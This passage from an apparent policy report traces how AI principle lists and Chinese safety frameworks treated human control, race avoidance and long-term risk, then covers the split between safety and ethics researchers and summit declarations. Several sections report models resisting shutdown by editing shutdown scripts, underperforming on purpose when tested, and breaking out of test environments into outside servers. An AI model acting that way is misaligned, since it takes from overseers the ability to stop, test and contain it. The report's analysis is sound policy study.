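Amodei expects such steps to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that attract staff or customers, but it's harder to see it working for a long delay, which gives competitors time to catch up and win customers with better models. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states would continue.

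His second essay therefore also outlines a law, with required risk assessments, audits, embedded outside evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and rules on the pace of development. The lawsuit gives companies another reason to want such a law. One of the plaintiffs' points is that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down. If Congress set the pace, the companies could slow down without having to make an agreement with each other.

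## How did Chinese principle documents treat control and long-term risk?

The Beijing AI Principles, published by a Chinese research institute in 2019, are one of the few lists that mention both a race and superintelligence. They warn against a "malicious AI race" and encourage research on the risks of AGI. China's national lists of 2019 and 2021 do neither, although the 2021 list is stronger on human control than the Asilomar list. Since 2024, a standards committee guided by China's internet regulator has described, in more detail each year, how AI might escape human control.

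### The early lists

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), its partners in the release were Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

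Zeng was also first author on *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which compared 27 lists and recommended long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence. The Beijing list's "Long-term Planning" item encourages research on the risks of both. The paper also put Asilomar's race avoidance principle under "collaboration", and the Beijing list covers the race under "Harmony and Cooperation". Zeng therefore knew the Asilomar list well, and he seems to have used his own findings to fill a gap he had noticed in other lists.

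It is harder to show that he was in personal contact with Western researchers of long-term risk before he wrote the list. The two communities were certainly talking. *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019), a talk given at a conference on beneficial AGI in January 2019, presented Chinese perspectives and translated the OpenAI Charter's warning about a competitive race into Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) places the conference in Puerto Rico and lists Daniela Amodei, then at OpenAI, among the guests. But Tse's talk is not evidence that the Beijing drafters heard or needed it.

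The Beijing list is less precise than Asilomar's on the AI race and human values. It doesn't specify whether companies or countries are racing, or why this is harmful, so it omits Asilomar's point about cutting corners on safety. It says research and development should "conform to human values", which is a duty for researchers and doesn't mention the goals of the systems they build. Translation probably doesn't explain these differences, because greentfrapp (2019), in *Beijing's AI Principles*, worked from the Chinese original and found some mistranslations but no significant difference.

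The AI HLEG had moved AGI to a footnote only seven weeks before the Beijing AI Principles were released. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) found the Beijing list more substantial than the OECD's, partly because the Beijing list acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence, but criticized its lack of concrete steps.

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019), which China's science ministry had set up, published eight principles on 17 June. The last one calls for continued research on the potential risks of 更高级人工智能, "more advanced AI". DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) translates this as "increasingly advanced AI". The principle resembles Beijing's "Long-term Planning" but doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its wording is broad enough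 to include a slightly better translation program. This report treats the two terms as absent from the committee's list rather than dropped, because the committee doesn't acknowledge the Beijing list as a source.

The same committee's Ethical Norms of September 2021 don't mention AGI either. But their norm on controllability gives people the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to withdraw from it or stop the system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. This covers both parts of human control more explicitly than Asilomar principle 16. However, these rights mostly suit people who are using a service. A resident who dislikes the city's cameras, for example, has no service to withdraw from.

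| Idea | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | National principles, June 2019 | Ethical Norms, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Controllability" as a way to reduce risk | "Secure/safe and controllable" systems | A right to refuse, leave or stop an AI system |
| Human values | Research should "conform to human values" | AI development should conform to human values and ethics | AI work should follow shared human values |
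| Race | Avoid a "malicious AI race" | Open and orderly competition | Orderly market competition |
| AGI and superintelligence | Research on their risks | Research on the risks of "more advanced AI" | None |

### What "controllable" means

The Chinese word for "controllable" is 可控, and a sentence can use it without saying who does the controlling. It often follows 安全, which means both "safe" and "secure".

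Suppose a city lets AI run its traffic lights. In a technical sense, the system is controllable if it reliably does what its designers intended. The police might call it controllable if an officer can switch the lights back to manual. The government may care more whether officials can inspect the system and whether a foreign supplier can cut it off. The system could meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

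The neighbouring words usually show which meaning the drafters intended. In the Beijing list, "controllability" comes after maturity, robustness and reliability, so it is mainly a technical quality. A Chinese industry alliance's draft pledge from the same month describes "secure/safe and controllable" systems as ones that people can supervise and "promptly" take over, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline ‘Joint Pledge’*. The 2021 norms go further because they include a right to stop a system even when nothing has gone wrong.

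The national principles of June 2019 are the hardest to interpret. One principle lists 可控性 ("controllability") with transparency, explainability and reliability, which suggests a technical quality. But it also calls for the ability to assess AI safety and to exercise 管控, a word that combines "manage" and "control" and could describe a government agency's work as well as an engineer's. It doesn't specify who should have this ability.

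The political meaning was familiar to Chinese readers. Daly and colleagues cite translator Graham Webster's observation that "secure/safe and controllable" fits broader trends in how China governs digital technology. Later documents make it easier to separate dependence on foreign suppliers from loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists foreign export restrictions as a supply-chain risk and, separately, AI "becoming uncontrollable" as an ethical risk.

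### From a future risk to a present fault

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It repeats the 2021 demand that AI always remain under human control. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote its framework to implement the initiative. The framework appeared in September 2024, ten months after China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

Loss of control is the last risk listed in this first version. The risk is that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The only control-related technical remedy TC260 assigns to this risk is emergency measures for AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. A power company could use them to shut down a faulty system, but they would hardly help against one that had copied itself onto computers elsewhere.

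The framework has better advice on dependence, the danger that AI4People described. It says users in key sectors should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. TC260 also asks developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep "value and ethical risks" controllable, but it doesn't say whose values it means.

China's July 2025 action plan for global AI governance includes safety and controllability among its principles, alongside respect for national sovereignty. The second version of the framework, published two months later, is much more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that it calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people make the final decision, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. It also adds a principle on preventing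 loss of control. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance because the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

One-click control works only if the system can't disable the button. A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described this problem. It cites reports that some models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown scripts. Others reportedly performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test and into outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges both the controllability and the 可中断性 ("interruptibility") of AI. The 2019 lists had no separate word for the ability to stop a system.

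The new version also classifies the problem differently. It lists disobedience and deception among the safety faults of models themselves, alongside made-up answers, but still treats AI escaping human control altogether as a side effect of AI's development. Disobedience and deception appear on the second page of risks, whereas the 2024 version listed loss of control after discrimination and changing views on employment.

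Value alignment also appears in version 3.0, in two senses. TC260 warns that too little "safety alignment" in training leaves a model unable to internalise safety rules. This first sense is fairly close to Asilomar principle 10, because it concerns what the system has learned to aim for. TC260 also writes that false or biased training data can harm a model's "value alignment" (价值观对齐) and lead it to produce illegal content. In China, illegal content includes politically forbidden content, so a model could count as well aligned in this second sense for refusing to discuss a protest.

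### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The passage about goals is closer to the problem behind Asilomar principle 10 than anything in the lists of 2019 and 2021.

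jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. He adds that the essay may express only the journal's own view and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. But the warning was no slip by an editor, since Qiushi repeated it eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), on its website.

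The remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust by starting with "low-sensitivity" cooperation, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it is a slow way to respond if frontier models are already escaping their constraints. The essay mentions joint risk assessment only as an area where distrust between major powers has blocked progress.

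Qing Yuan also wants the "common values of all humanity" to shape AI's values, but in a passage about exchange between civilisations that is unconnected to the warning about goals. Earlier, the essay argues that Western countries start from individual rights while developing countries also stress the public interest and fair development. The essay therefore leaves open whose values AI should have, as the Asilomar list did.

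The essay calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Version 3.0 of the framework and a July commentary on Qiushi's website contain nearly the same sentence. All three probably follow Xi's speech in Shanghai that month, in which he used the phrase about human control, so they are closer to one statement than to three, and the number of Chinese documents on control can mislead. The guarantee of control also changed, from the individual's right to refuse or stop a system in 2021 to laws and monitoring in 2026.

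### Why control stayed

The Beijing list may have included AGI because research institutes wrote it, and Zeng had already studied the topic. But that doesn't explain why the ministry committee's list left AGI out three weeks later, since Daly and colleagues describe the committee's members as researchers too. Perhaps researchers write more cautiously for a ministry. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the influence of academic debate on Chinese policy as limited. The topic has since reached the official press, however. In January 2026, People's Daily (人民日报) published *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a conversation with Zeng about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence.

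The state's interest in control explains more. Sheehan and Singer point out that AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. A government that already wants to control information has little reason to delete "control" from a list of principles, which may be why the idea lasted in China while race avoidance did not. This self-interest makes the concern more credible, since a ruling party has a great deal to lose if nobody can stop an AI system.

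Diplomacy also plays a part. The Beijing list and the frameworks came out in English, and the 2023 initiative was a foreign-policy document from the start. The clearest example is the July commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). It is about two OpenAI models that broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Like Russell, Zhong Yan argues that such a system needs no malice to get out of control, only a goal and enough tools, and that people must choose its goals carefully. Zhong Yan then blames American policy for paying too little attention to safety.

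The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the following month a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a British test environment. So the problem isn't limited to American policy. The same newspaper carried a report that China's Global Times had attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. Chinese state media can evidently take loss of control seriously and still treat efforts to avoid a race as a trick to hold China back.

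But diplomacy explains the frameworks poorly. Sheehan and Singer note that the regulator presented version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly met a week later, and that the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. They conclude that the main audience is domestic. Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that version 3.0 also came out at the cybersecurity week. Its drafters had another reason to write about shutdown and deception, because models had begun to resist shutdown and to deceive, which drafters in 2019 could only speculate about.

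### Do these texts bind anyone?

Daly and colleagues objected in 2019 that the Chinese lists had no legal force. None of the frameworks is binding either, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told CCTV's news service in *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still judge companies against version 3.0 when supervising them. A company that ignores it would therefore take a risk even without breaking a law.

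Guidance can also become rules quickly in China. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and some of those standards were in force by October 2025. But the ones Sheehan and Singer mention cover labels on AI-generated content. They write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. The objection was therefore still largely right about loss of control in 2025.

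It is somewhat weaker now. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260 also published ethics guidelines for AI applications that month. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) lists "Control Remains with Humans" as one of nine principles, but SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) says they create no new rules.

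A Chinese foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research on a broader AI law. Such a law could let anyone enforce the right, set out in the 2021 norms, to stop using an AI service at any time. But the norms did not include a way for one person to stop a system that a company or ministry runs for millions of people.

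## Who wrote the lists, and who thought long-term risk belonged in them?

Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi each worked on IEEE's guidelines, AI4People and the EU guidelines. Richard Mallah and Jaan Tallinn, who had close ties to the Future of Life Institute, each had a role in only one of the three. People who worked on several lists could have carried ideas from one to the next, but the overlap doesn't explain why some ideas didn't carry over, because people who served together disagreed about long-term risk. This was part of a wider disagreement between researchers who study the harm AI does now, such as discrimination and surveillance, and those who worry about much more advanced AI.

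### The same names on three documents

The names in the table come from the documents themselves. IEEE's First Edition lists its executive committee and the chairs of its chapter committees, AI4People lists Floridi and colleagues as authors, and the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* end with the names of the group's members.

| Person | IEEE initiative, 2019 | AI4People, 2018 | AI HLEG, December 2018 |
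|---|---|---|---|
| Raja Chatila | Chair of the initiative | Author | Member |
| Virginia Dignum | Executive committee | Author | Member |
| Francesca Rossi | Executive committee; co-chair for embedding values | Author | Member |
| Luciano Floridi | Not listed | Author and chair | Member |
| Richard Mallah | Executive committee; co-chair for superintelligence | Not listed | Not listed |
| Malo Bourgon | Co-chair for superintelligence | Not listed | Not listed |
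| Jaan Tallinn | Not listed | Not listed | Member |
| Thomas Metzinger | Not listed | Not listed | Member |

IEEE's list covers only the leaders of its initiative, so someone whom it doesn't list may still have contributed to a chapter.

The overlap between AI4People and the AI HLEG probably mattered most. Four of AI4People's 13 authors sat on the AI HLEG, which adopted all five of AI4People's principles in its draft. The industry lobby association Digitaleurope also linked the two groups, since its Patrice Chazerand co-wrote AI4People and its head, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, was a member of the AI HLEG.

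This overlap doesn't mean a small circle controlled the lists. The European Commission chose the AI HLEG's members from nearly 500 applications, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). Anyone looking for AI ethics experts in 2018 would have wanted people who had already worked on guidelines. There weren't many of them, so some overlap would have been likely even if nobody had planned it.

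Membership is also a poor guide to opinions. Rossi had wanted value alignment to cover more systems than the Asilomar list did, whereas Dignum reportedly threatened to leave the AI HLEG over its passage on long-term concerns. Dignum and Mallah both sat on IEEE's executive committee in 2019, when IEEE published its guidelines without the chapter on superintelligence. Mallah had led the work on that chapter, so Dignum's membership alone doesn't explain the omission. The First Edition doesn't show what either of them thought of the decision.

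Long-term risk had more support around the AI HLEG than its list of members shows, because people outside the group also influenced its text. CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) reports that Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin advised the AI HLEG. Both worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had co-founded. Metzinger had help from Olle Häggström.

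### Did funding decide who opposed long-term risk?

EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) found that at least nine of the AI HLEG's academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's research group at Oxford, and he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles. Floridi replied that funders had no influence on his work. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto said that industry funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because critics of the industry are less likely to apply for positions it pays for.

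Companies also held many seats themselves. Breton (2022), answering for the Commission, said 23 of the 50 final members came from industry. According to internal documents cited by EUobserver, the Commission had originally planned for fewer company representatives and more from civil society.

All this helps to explain why the EU guidelines have no red lines, but it explains much less about AGI. People who wanted long-term risk in the lists also relied on technology fortunes, including Tallinn's and Elon Musk's. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who refused Google funding, told EUobserver that avoiding the industry's money is nearly impossible in AI research. He was at Microsoft Research when he co-wrote a sharp critique of AI ethics statements.

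### Two research communities

That critique, made in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019), comes from the community usually called AI ethics. The community's best-known conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, grew out of meetings of computer scientists, statisticians and ethicists. According to Greene and colleagues, President Obama's 2014 call for a review of "big data" prompted these meetings.

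The AI safety community grew up around research centres and donors concerned with human extinction. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates the founding of the Cambridge centre to 2012 and that of the Future of Life Institute to May 2014. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) noted that AI safety still had no independent conference, although workshops on it had become a regular part of the large machine learning conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

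*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the AI safety community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, choose a career using the community's advice, and then build language models at a company while reading safety papers on the forums. Many members share ideas from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

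*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, repeats the study's warnings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture. Both are reasonable concerns about any close-knit group. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so their study can't show whether the AI ethics community is any different.

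The two communities also have different funders. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, strengthened the safety community with grants, until his exchange went bankrupt the same year. On the other side, ten American foundations announced a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025, with $500 million to spend over five years. According to bradleclerc's personal newsletter, *Closing the Gap*, the coalition's five focus areas include democracy, education and labour, but none mentions alignment research. The newsletter compares the $500 million to about four years of AI safety spending by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By that comparison, the coalition would spend $100 million a year and Open Philanthropy roughly $125 million.

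Safety and ethics researchers also use different vocabularies. Suppose a program for sorting job applications keeps rejecting women. A safety researcher would probably say that its objective was badly specified, and might worry about what a more capable system would do with a similar mistake. An ethics researcher would more likely ask whose past decisions the program had learned from, who benefits from using it and who can appeal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes safety researchers as treating alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as treating it as a problem of justice.

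This helps explain how "value alignment" could change meaning so easily. Someone who works on justice would naturally ask which humans' values AI should be aligned with, and IBM asked nearly the same question in its guide for designers. Asilomar principle 10 is instead about assuring a system's goals, whoever chose them.

### Measuring the distance

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6% used only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both.

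Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers from the same community, compared with about half if researchers had picked partners regardless of community. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of researchers from different communities were connected by five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when community labels were assigned at random.

But the 83.1% seems to exclude a large group. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their own community. For every 100 collaborations between the two sides, these rates imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Together, those are 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%. The figure therefore fits a calculation with only two groups, although 51% of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords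 from both. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out or assigned each of them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also find that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the network's general shape, in which a few people write papers with very many others.

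The study may also understate the division because its sources leave out the forums where much of the safety community meets. It starts in 2020, so it can't show how separate the communities were when drafters wrote the first lists.

Some members of the drafting groups evidently thought present and future harms belonged in the same document. Metzinger wanted the EU guidelines to set red lines for present uses of AI and also to treat long-term risk seriously. Yi Zeng put both fairness and superintelligence into the Beijing AI Principles.

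### What critics in AI ethics wanted from the lists

The lists disappointed many people in AI ethics too. Greene and colleagues analysed seven public statements from 2015 to 2018 to identify the assumptions behind them, rather than to count principles. The statements included those of the Partnership on AI and OpenAI, the Montreal and Toronto declarations, and the announcement of an ethics board by Axon, which sells police weapons and body cameras. The lead author labelled passages by theme and the other two reviewed the results.

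They found that the statements treat AI as inevitable and present better design by experts as the answer to its problems. Design decisions get close attention, but business decisions don't. No statement offers "not building" as a real alternative. The Toronto Declaration comes closest, suggesting that companies "should consider" not deploying a system if the risk of discrimination is too high.

This is a complaint about missing human control, though Greene and colleagues don't use the term. A list that covers only how to build a system well leaves out the choice, in Asilomar principle 16, of whether to delegate a decision to AI at all. Someone who wants to keep facial recognition out of policing and someone who wants to keep superintelligence from being built both need a list that includes the option of not building or using a system.

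Greene and colleagues also overlooked the idea of race avoidance. They describe OpenAI's Charter as collaborating on "value-aligned, safety-conscious" projects in the present and near term, but the Charter promised to stop competing with such a project if it came close to building AGI. Careful critics from one community thus mistook the best-known company promise on race avoidance for ordinary cooperation.

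### The case for leaving long-term risk out

Critics want long-term risk kept out of principle lists mainly because they think it is speculative, distracts from the people AI harms now, and flatters developers.

A principle is useful only if someone can tell whether a developer has followed it. In 2019 an auditor could compare a lending program's error rates for different groups, but had no way to check whether a future AGI would keep its goals. The expected-impact argument behind Asilomar principle 21 also requires a probability that nobody had. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which could be as serious as many present harms, but a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to only eight. Since nobody could tell these probabilities apart, critics could fairly object that the argument let people give the risk any priority they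 liked.

Vassilis Galanos raised a related doubt about expertise in a 2019 article on "prestigious commentators". He examined how people famous for other things, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, gained authority on AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. This doubt is a good reason to discount a celebrity's forecast, but it doesn't apply to AI researchers such as Stuart Russell.

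The second reason is what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. Money, talent and attention are limited, so whatever goes to unlikely future disasters can't go to people whom AI already harms, many of whom belong to marginalised groups. Those people have to wait until speculative risks are under control, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors made this case in March 2023 in reply to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. They wanted attention on AI companies' exploitative practices rather than on imaginary "powerful digital minds".

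The AI HLEG offers some support for the argument, because it spent time on AGI that it could have spent on citizen scoring.

The third reason is that companies can gain from warning about long-term risk. A company that warns that its product might one day overpower humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product is. The warning presents the company's own engineers as the people best placed to prevent the disaster, and it shifts attention from what managers decide to what machines might do. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes an essay that describes shaping the debate about the AI industry as "itself a form of power". On this view, a company can adopt a principle about superintelligence without losing anything today, but a principle on discrimination could lose it a customer.

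### Replies to the critics

Much of the debate depends on the labels "near-term" and "long-term". In a 2019 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two kinds of concern are connected, because decisions about today's systems affect how well people can deal with later ones. For example, a regulator that learns to inspect hiring software acquires staff and legal powers it would also need to inspect a more dangerous system. The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, though Ó hÉigeartaigh had an interest in its conclusion because he worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

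In a conference paper the following year, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that people use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different contrasts: how capable the AI is, how soon and for how long its effects are felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An issue is often near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, a government that records everyone's movements with cameras it already owns is using present technology, but the effects on political life could last for generations.

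The AI HLEG's members disagreed about how certain the dangers were, but by labelling them "longer-term concerns", the group also made a prediction about when they would arise. A reader could take that prediction as a reason to wait.

The distraction argument is weaker when applied to the lists themselves, because adding a sentence on shutting down advanced AI doesn't remove any protection for job applicants. The Asilomar list devotes five of its 23 principles to longer-term issues and also covers privacy and judicial transparency. The argument is stronger for drafters' time and research money, which are limited, but it still depends on how people would otherwise have used them. If Musk hadn't given his $10 million to AI safety, he wouldn't necessarily have given it to research on discrimination.

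The argument about flattery fits some texts better than others. It fits OpenAI's Charter, which presented the company as a suitable builder of AGI. It fits less well with the 2018 lists from Google, Microsoft and IBM, which left AGI out even though mentioning it would supposedly have been good advertising. A warning can also be both flattering and true. Whether a principle requires something of the company matters more. "Advanced AI could change history" requires nothing, but Asilomar principle 22 calls for strict control measures on systems that improve themselves, which could be expensive.

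These replies don't show that long-term risk belonged in every list. A hospital's rules for diagnostic software can leave out superintelligence without loss. The omission is harder to defend in texts presented as covering AI in general, or in those from companies trying to build AGI.

### What changed after 2023

The objection that the scenarios are speculative had weakened by 2026, because drafters could by then cite real cases of models that had interfered with their own shutdown or broken out of test environments.

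These cases don't show how likely extinction is. A model that edits a shutdown script may only be trying to finish its task, and getting out of a test is much easier than permanently escaping human control. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk, and some such assumptions are still needed to get from today's incidents to the worst outcome. But drafters can now justify a principle on control without appealing to that outcome, because smaller failures have already happened.

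The distraction argument has become more important, since long-term risk now gets far more attention than it did in 2019. Bareis and colleagues note that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen echoed a 2023 warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. The Commission's own expert group had put AGI in a footnote. If attention to future risks crowds out attention to present ones, the effect should be easier to see now.

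Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Their survey experiments, published in 2025, included more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that the public isn't distracted in this way, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of officials and funders, who have to choose between projects.

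Roytburg and Miller write that major international reports on AI safety have concentrated on control and existential risk and largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's Recommendation covers bias but largely neglects control and existential risk. They are mostly right about UNESCO. But the report they cite as neglecting bias, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, has a section on bias directly before the one on loss of control.

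The claim that warnings flatter developers has become harder to judge. Companies still benefit from looking powerful, but the antitrust suit of September 2026 showed that warnings can now also hurt them.

The line between present and future harm has also shifted. When two OpenAI models escaped a test and got into Hugging Face's servers, the breach had an actual victim and also showed the kind of behaviour that safety researchers had warned about. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a definition that would cover both kinds of harm by counting any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety. This would make a biased bail program a safety problem. It would also make it harder to tell which harms a list has left out, since a drafter could promise "safety" and mean only one kind.

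Some institutions have brought the two sides together. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists both Tallinn and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the experts behind UNESCO's first draft. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the two sides also share methods. Ethics researchers could audit models for bias using the safety community's tools for looking inside them, and safety researchers could borrow ways of asking the public which values AI should follow.

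Drafters can agree on some principles without settling the dispute. The OECD's 2024 clause on overriding and decommissioning AI systems came out of discussions about loss of control, but it applies equally to a welfare program that wrongly cuts off people's benefits, so someone who considers superintelligence absurd can support it. Value alignment in the Asilomar sense is harder to agree on because it matters most for highly autonomous systems, and a drafter who doesn't expect such systems has little reason to ask what their goals will be.

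## What happened to loss of control in summit declarations from 2023?

Governments first put loss of control into a joint declaration in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park AI summit in Britain, where they called it "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Ministers described the danger in more detail in Seoul six months later. The Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of 2026 leave out loss of control, but by then the EU had copied the Bletchley phrase into its AI Act and required companies to address it. None of these summit texts mentions the race between AI developers.

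### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two public warnings about AI followed within six months. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training and described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it. The statement doesn't mention a race or ask any company to slow down, which probably made it easier for the heads of three competing companies to sign.

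Governments followed the May statement more closely than the March letter, addressing the danger of AI but not the competition to build it. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks the government wanted to discuss at the summit. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.

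Participants agreed to the declaration on the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), so diplomats must have settled most of the wording beforehand. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

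### "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments wrote that substantial risks could come from "potential intentional misuse" or from unintended issues of control. Misuse means that the system does what a person with bad aims wants, while loss of control means that it does something its operators did not want.

"Intent" is a narrower standard than the "human values" of Asilomar principle 10. Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to reduce fraud losses, and the agent freezes the accounts of thousands of honest customers. The bank didn't intend this, so it is an alignment problem in the Bletchley sense. If the bank instead tells the agent to sell elderly customers insurance they don't need, and the agent does so, it is aligned with the bank's intent. Only a standard that refers to values would count the agent itself as misaligned.

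The narrower word "intent" suited a text that both the United States and China were supposed to sign. Governments with different political systems would have had trouble agreeing whose values AI should follow, but could agree much more easily that it should do what its operators mean. "Alignment with human intent" still covers a system's aims as well as its behaviour, at least by implication, so it is closer to the Asilomar sense of value alignment than anything in the OECD or UNESCO principles.

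The declaration's wording is also milder than that of the British agenda, which included "loss of control" where the declaration has only "issues of control". Without the drafts, we can't tell whether another government asked for the change or British officials proposed the milder wording from the start. The governments did accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", so they can't have been avoiding alarming language altogether.

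Elsewhere, the declaration lists "appropriate human oversight" as one of ten topics in a paragraph on AI that people already use in areas such as housing and education. The governments did not address human control in the Asilomar sense, meaning the choice of which decisions to hand to AI. For example, a country that let software run its courts would have no "unintended" problem of control if the software worked as planned.

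The closest the governments came to discussing competition was to cite "the acceleration of investment in technology" as a reason to understand the risks urgently. They did not say that the investment might make developers less careful.

### The G7 code

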